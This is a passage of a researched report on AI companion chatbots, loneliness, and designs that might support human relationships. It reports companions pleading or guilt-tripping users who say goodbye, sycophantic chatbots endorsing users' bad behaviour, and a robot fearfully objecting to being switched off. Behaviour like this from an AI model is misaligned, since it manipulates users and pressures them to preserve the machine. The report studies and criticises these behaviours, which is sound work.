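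The two AI judges ranked the conversations fairly similarly overall but reached opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons. Singh and colleagues trace this to how the judges used the low end of the scale, where 0 meant that the chatbot maintained a boundary and 1 meant that it was neutral. A judge who gave 1 to an ordinary answer about homework and 0 to a polite refusal of love would conclude that the chatbot did better under pressure, while a judge who gave both answers 0 would see no difference. Both judges ranked the eight models in the same order, so the test is more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how much worse a model gets under pressure.

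The original INTIMA scores came from one AI judge that read each reply once. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) used three judges on the same kinds of behaviour, and all three disagreed with one another in only about 1.6% of cases. Adding judges makes the scores steadier, but it can't show whether the behaviour affects anyone's life.

To measure social harm, researchers would have to know what users did after talking to a companion. One Reddit user in Agarwal and colleagues' data described sharing good news with a companion, which replied that the user should also meet people and tell them. INTIMA would probably score this reply well for directing the user to humans. The user was shocked, and did not mention in the post whether they told anyone.

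A chatbot could pass all these tests while its users see less of their friends, because a polite, useful answer can replace a phone call as easily as an affectionate one. It could also fail for being too warm yet do little harm, as Kirk and colleagues' results suggest. Model tests are useful for catching plainly bad behaviour before release, such as telling a teenager to hide things from her parents. Before using them to measure social harm, researchers would have to give people models with different scores and check whether the scores predict whom those people see six months later.

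## Which designs would support human ties rather than replace them?

Suppose a man who talks to an AI companion every evening has not spoken to his brother since they argued in the spring. The companion could suggest that he call his brother, help him prepare for the conversation, or introduce him to someone new. Its designers could also limit his time with it, make it less affectionate, stop it from pleading with him when he leaves, or end the program after a set number of weeks. Any of these might lead him to spend more time with people. Researchers have tested a few of them directly, but the case for the rest depends mostly on older research.

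### Rehearsing a real conversation

The man may be putting off the call because he doesn't know how to begin it, and the relief he feels each time he puts it off may make him more likely to do so again. Practising an opening line might help him start.

*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Difficult Conversations* (Maheshka, Folk and Dunn, 2026) describes the most direct test of whether AI can support human ties. People who used AI to prepare for a hard conversation were more likely to have it than people who used AI for something unrelated. The Association for Psychological Science reports that this preparation did not affect how people rated the real conversation, which eases the worry that a supportive chatbot might make it disappointing. Dunn thinks the main benefit was working out how to start.

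Both groups used AI, so contact with a chatbot cannot explain the result. But the comparison group did not prepare in any other way, and people might have done just as well by making notes or asking a friend. That possibility is worth taking seriously because, in a trial described in Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?* (2025), one session with Amanda, a GPT-4o chatbot for couples, helped people with a relationship conflict about as much as a writing exercise did.

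Practice with an AI might also make people better listeners. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) randomly assigned 968 American adults to an instructional video, personal feedback from an AI coach, both, or neither. As its title indicates, practice improved participants' empathic communication. But the experiment took about 20 minutes, so it cannot show whether anyone listened better to a friend a month later.

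*Conversation Coach* (2026) describes a voice system that tens of thousands of managers can use to rehearse difficult conversations at work. They seem to save it for the hardest ones. This pattern suits a tool meant to support human contact, because people use it for a particular conversation and then stop. Its developers acknowledge they have not shown that the practice improves real conversations.

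Rehearsal could fail if the chatbot takes the user's side. Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?* describes a study in which chatbots affirmed users' views of personal disputes more often than people did, and sometimes endorsed bad behaviour. Users found these answers more trustworthy, which made them more likely to come back. The man might therefore come away from his companion believing that his brother owes him an apology. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that flattery from AI also makes dealing with people feel harder over time. This is compatible with Maheshka's result, since preparing for one conversation is very different from having a chatbot agree with you for months.

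A better rehearsal partner would play the brother realistically, which may mean he is still angry. It should also ask when the man plans to call his brother, because he could otherwise practise every night and never call.

### Prompts to contact someone the user knows

A companion could also ask, "Have you told your sister about this?" and offer to place the call. This fits older research on internet use, in which Dutch teenagers who messaged existing friends more also saw their friends more.

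The nearest test used a simpler technology, the Amazon Echo voice assistant. In *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults*, Jones, Yan and colleagues (2024) gave Echo devices to 34 people aged 50 to 98 who lived alone in independent living facilities. Participants were to use the device for at least half an hour a day for 12 weeks, following a routine of greetings, jokes, riddles, meditation, music and calls to people they already knew. Some had an Echo Show, which has a screen for video calls, and the others had an audio-only Echo Dot.

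| Median change after 12 weeks | Video device (16 people) | Audio device (18 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | −0.45 | −0.15 |
| Perceived social support (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.76 | +0.25 |

The study had no group without a device, so it cannot show that the Echo made anyone less lonely. It also took place just after many American cities had relaxed their pandemic restrictions, when older people's loneliness might have fallen anyway.

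The comparison between devices is more useful but still weak. Everyone in the same facility got the same device, so if one facility had started a weekly lunch, its device would have appeared to help. The published averages are also inconsistent. Loneliness fell by 0.20 points when calculated from the before and after scores, but by 0.27 when calculated from the changes reported for the two groups.

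If the difference is real, the calls may explain it. In *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026), Jones recalls a participant who used his Echo to video-call a niece he hadn't seen for a long time. The Echo helped him as a telephone, which is little evidence about whether its own conversation was good company. But Jones and colleagues did not test whether calls accounted for the benefit, and the most common activity was music. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same device and randomly varying whether it suggests calls.

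It is also unclear when a companion should prompt users to seek human company. PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* describes a proposal that chatbots encourage offline company after emotionally intense conversations. But by then the user may have said everything they wanted to say and feel no need to repeat it to a friend or relative. A prompt near the start might work better, while the user still wants to talk.

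Prompts to contact a particular person could do harm if that person is a bully or a violent partner, so users should choose the names and be able to remove them. Prompts could also come too early, and a nightly reminder to ring a friend might make a withdrawn person more guarded, as questions about future plans can.

### Introductions to other people

Some users have nobody to name. A companion could introduce two people who are both caring for a parent with dementia, or point a user to a local walking group.

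The evidence for introducing users to each other comes mainly from Li's trial, in which texting a fellow student relieved loneliness and texting a chatbot did not. An introduction would also give users the chance to support someone else, which Li told UBC is missing from conversations with a chatbot. But two app users who live 300 miles apart would have less to build a friendship on than students at the same university.

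Some products already involve more than one person. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) mention Pengu, an app in which two people look after a virtual pet together, and ElliQ, a tabletop robot that helps older people exchange messages and video calls with their families. They argue that a companion that can talk to only one person at a time competes directly with human company. According to *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the Japanese developers of PARO, a robot seal for hospitals and nursing homes, intended it partly to help residents communicate with one another. These products show that shared use is possible, but they are not evidence that it leads to friendship.

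Introductions are also the riskiest of these designs. A withdrawn person who writes to a stranger and gets no reply experiences another rejection, and a service full of lonely people would attract fraudsters. Referring the user to a group with a human organiser would reduce both risks, and would resemble the small groups that many hikikomori services offer after individual support.

### Time limits and break reminders

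Limits on use help only if people spend some of the time they save with others, as people who left Facebook did in Allcott and colleagues' experiment.

Knox and colleagues cite a more direct test of a limit, in which Hunt and colleagues restricted social media use to 30 minutes a day. Loneliness and depression fell over three weeks. But someone who closes a companion app may have no one else to write to, whereas someone who closes Instagram can still message the same friends elsewhere.

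Zhao and colleagues found that a two-week break from AI increased contact with other people, but the break was complete. With a daily limit of an hour, people could still ask ChatGPT for a recipe instead of phoning an aunt.

Reminders are weaker than limits because users can dismiss them. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions. Such a reminder might help someone who has lost track of time, but a girl who skips band practice for a 40-minute chat would not see it.

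A fixed limit could also end a conversation in the middle of a crisis, or send the user to another app. A limit that users set themselves would avoid some of these problems. Someone who plays football on Thursdays could ask the companion to stop at six that day.

### A less relationship-seeking manner

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues is good evidence that designers can make a companion less like a friend with little lasting downside. The warmer chatbots made people more attached without improving their social health.

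Some older people may be worse off if designers take this too far. *Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults*, an earlier study of Echo users aged 75 and over, found that loneliness fell as people treated the device more like a person. But people who were lonelier at the start were also more inclined to treat it that way. They had the most room to improve, so the link does not establish that seeing the Echo as a person helped them.

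Designers should also consider people who never wanted a companion. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a 28-day trial in which researchers told some people to talk to ChatGPT about personal topics and others about non-personal ones. Its full title says that AI support "shifts preferences even when it is not" chosen. If that finding holds, an assistant that responds to a question about train times by asking how the user feels could gradually change whom the user confides in. However, the preferences people report in a survey may not match whom they actually call.

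A chatbot can be kind without claiming to have missed the user. Removing such claims seems safer than making every reply formal, because formal replies may only drive lonely users to a warmer competitor.

### Goodbyes without pleas

As the Harvard analysis of farewells found, many companions respond to a goodbye with guilt or other emotional pressure.

Knox and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small robot called Nao objected fearfully when some participants were about to turn it off. Those participants left it on more often than people who heard no objection, and many mentioned compassion as a reason. This suggests that a machine's pleas can change what people do. The result may not carry over to companion apps, but app users have usually had much longer to become attached.

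Knox and colleagues call the underlying trait high attachment anxiety, which includes jealousy when a user mentions other people and distress when the user is away. They recommend replies such as "Enjoy your time with friends!" followed by a promise to be there afterwards. The encouragement seems harmless, but the promise reminds the user that the companion is always available, so a designer might do better to leave it out.

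Removing pleas for users to stay takes little work and loses nothing useful, so there is little reason to wait for a trial. It could still achieve little, because a company might drop the plea and send a notification ten minutes later, and because some users want a jealous partner. Character.AI, for example, has hosted a character called "possessive boyfriend".

### Planned endings

Human helpers usually expect their work to end. An AI companion can continue as long as the company runs it, and Knox and colleagues think this can become a burden. They quote a Replika user who worried what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to her. After reading that deleting his account would erase her, he felt unable to face her for a day, though he did not plan to stop using the app.

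Knox and colleagues connect such cases to a longer chain of causes. Most of it is conjecture, as they acknowledge:

| Proposed step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Software does not age, and companies want to keep users, so companions have no natural end | The incentive is clear, but its influence on design is a hypothesis |
| Short development cycles keep designers from seeing how long relationships turn out | Conjecture |
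| Users feel responsible for the companion and guilty about leaving | Accounts from Replika users |
| They spend less time with people as a result | Conjecture |
| Their wellbeing falls | Conjecture for this chain |

They suggest that a companion could become more independent over time, or reach the end of its story. Some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets popular in the 1990s, did something similar. If well kept, they could find a partner and leave, a happier ending for the owner than the death that followed neglect.

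Nobody has shown that a planned ending leads people back to their friends. After the Soulmate app closed, some users tried to recreate their companions elsewhere, and the same could happen after an ending that designers consider healthy. The danger is greatest if the ending comes before the user has anyone else.

A companion that offers a course with a specific purpose, such as six sessions of practice for returning to university, might avoid much of this because the user has a reason to expect the course to end. For open-ended companions, a more modest goal is to avoid sudden losses. Knox and colleagues recommend that companies publish a shutdown plan at launch and tell users about it before they become attached.

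### What a company loses when users need it less

These designs conflict with the way many companies make money. For example, the developers of XiaoIce, Microsoft's former chatbot, explicitly optimised it for engagement. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) argues more broadly that companion apps exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a product.

A companion can harm users without anyone intending it. Suppose a company tests two versions and keeps the one that brings more people back the next day. If that is the needier version, the company may adopt it without ever deciding to make users feel guilty. Knox and colleagues propose this kind of mechanism, which is plausible, but they did not test how often it happens.

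The conflict depends on how users pay. For a monthly subscription, a company's expected profit from one user is roughly:

$$V = \frac{p - kh}{c}$$

Here *p* is the monthly price, *h* is the hours the person uses the companion each month, *k* is the cost of running it for an hour, and *c* is the chance that the person cancels in any month. The average user stays for 1/*c* months. With invented figures of $10 a month, 30 hours of use, 10 cents an hour and a 5% chance of cancelling, the company expects to earn (10 − 3) ÷ 0.05, or $140.

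If a new design halves the hours and nobody cancels sooner, the figure rises to $170, because the company pays for less computing. But if users who have made friends no longer see a reason to pay, and cancellations rise to 8%, the figure falls to about $106. The change would lose the company money if cancellations passed about 6.1%. A subscription business can therefore give up hours of use more easily than it can give up customers. A business that sells advertising or charges by the message loses income when it loses either.

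Another buyer, such as a health service, might ease the conflict by paying for a companion according to how many users joined a group or resumed contact with relatives. The company would then have a reason to encourage users to spend time with other people. But a care home might also buy companions to employ fewer staff.

### Would the required reports reveal lost contact?

Companies have mostly announced measures to protect children. Knox and colleagues report that in late 2025 Character.AI decided to bar under-18s from open-ended chats, while OpenAI planned age checks and parental controls. These measures change who can use a chatbot or what it may do, but they do not show whether users are losing touch with people.

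California's companion law, SB 243, has a similar emphasis. According to Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025), its main duties require companies to have suicide prevention protocols, disclose that the chatbot is AI, and give minors regular reminders. As enacted in October 2025, the law requires a break reminder at least every three hours for users the company knows to be minors. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill on children's access.

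SB 243 also requires companies to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027. The reports must cover how often the company referred users to crisis services and how it handles users' suicidal thoughts. They would not include a user who has stopped seeing friends but never mentions suicide.

China's draft rules on human-like AI services, which its internet regulator published in December 2025, addressed human contact more directly. Under the draft, providers could not make replacing social interaction a design goal. They also had to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and let them leave easily. But a companion app can replace a user's evenings with friends even if the provider never made that a goal. Larger providers were to assess things such as hours of use, which would not show whether users saw less of other people.

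American lawsuits are unlikely to fill the gap. Knox and colleagues explain that US injury law focuses on physical harm and sets a very high standard for purely emotional harm. Someone whose friendships had faded would struggle to win a case.

A more useful report would include a survey asking randomly chosen users whom they had seen in the past week, with separate results for people who live alone. The survey alone could not show that the companion caused any decline in human contact. But companies often test new features on randomly chosen users, and regulators could require them to measure human contact in those tests and have outside researchers check the results.

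### People with nobody else

One objection to these designs is that restrictions would hurt isolated people most. *Like another human being in the room* describes Jack, a 92-year-old who had lost his wife after 76 years together. He played Scrabble with other residents in the afternoons and saw his family every week, but after dinner everyone went to their rooms. Eight weeks after getting a smart speaker, he said that it kept him company and that he felt less lonely.

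Jack is only one person, and he also used the speaker for music and crosswords. Still, a limit that switched it off in the evening would have removed company when nobody else was around. Dunn makes a similar point by comparing chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else. She told the Association for Psychological Science that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people or isolate them further.

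The objection is a good reason to be cautious about strict time limits and planned endings, and to test them first on people who have other company. It is a weak argument against removing pleas, and no argument against offering to introduce Jack to a neighbour who also dislikes the evenings.

Companions may also widen the gap between people with many friends and people with few. *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?* (Uğuz, 2026) argues that companies profit most from people who are likely to become attached, such as children and people who are grieving or isolated. Uğuz calls this discrimination based on vulnerability. The term is an awkward fit because discrimination usually means excluding people, while these companies want to attract them. But companies do have an incentive to attract vulnerable people wherever they earn more from users who cannot easily stop.

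Well-meant designs could widen the same gap. A prompt to ring a friend helps someone who has one, and rehearsal is most useful to someone who already has a conversation in mind. Early internet users with more social confidence also gained more from going online. A company that offered only prompts and rehearsal might help its users on average without helping the most isolated. Introductions are harder to do well, but they are the only design here aimed at people with no one to call.

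### Deciding for adults

The other objection is that adults should be free to spend time with a chatbot instead of other people. If a woman lives alone, likes it, and enjoys talking to Replika, a company that keeps suggesting she see people is treating her preferences as a mistake.

However, current companions that plead with a user to stay are already designed to influence how she spends her evening, and removing the plea gives her more freedom. Knox and colleagues also distinguish what people want now from what they want for themselves, as with a smoker who asks for a cigarette but wishes to quit. A user might similarly want another hour with a companion but also want to be someone who sees friends on Fridays. Helping her see those friends is not paternalistic if she has said she wants to be that person.

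The companion could therefore ask new users what they want from it, and ask again every few months. Those who want to see more people could choose prompts and limits, and others could turn them off. Children are a different case, since parents and schools already make many such decisions for them.

This would not reach everyone. The 22-year-old who has stopped answering his friends might turn the prompts off on the first day. A company could offer them again later, or ask whether he would like help with his university. If he keeps refusing, the experience of hikikomori services favours accepting his answer and keeping some contact open, rather than forcing the matter.
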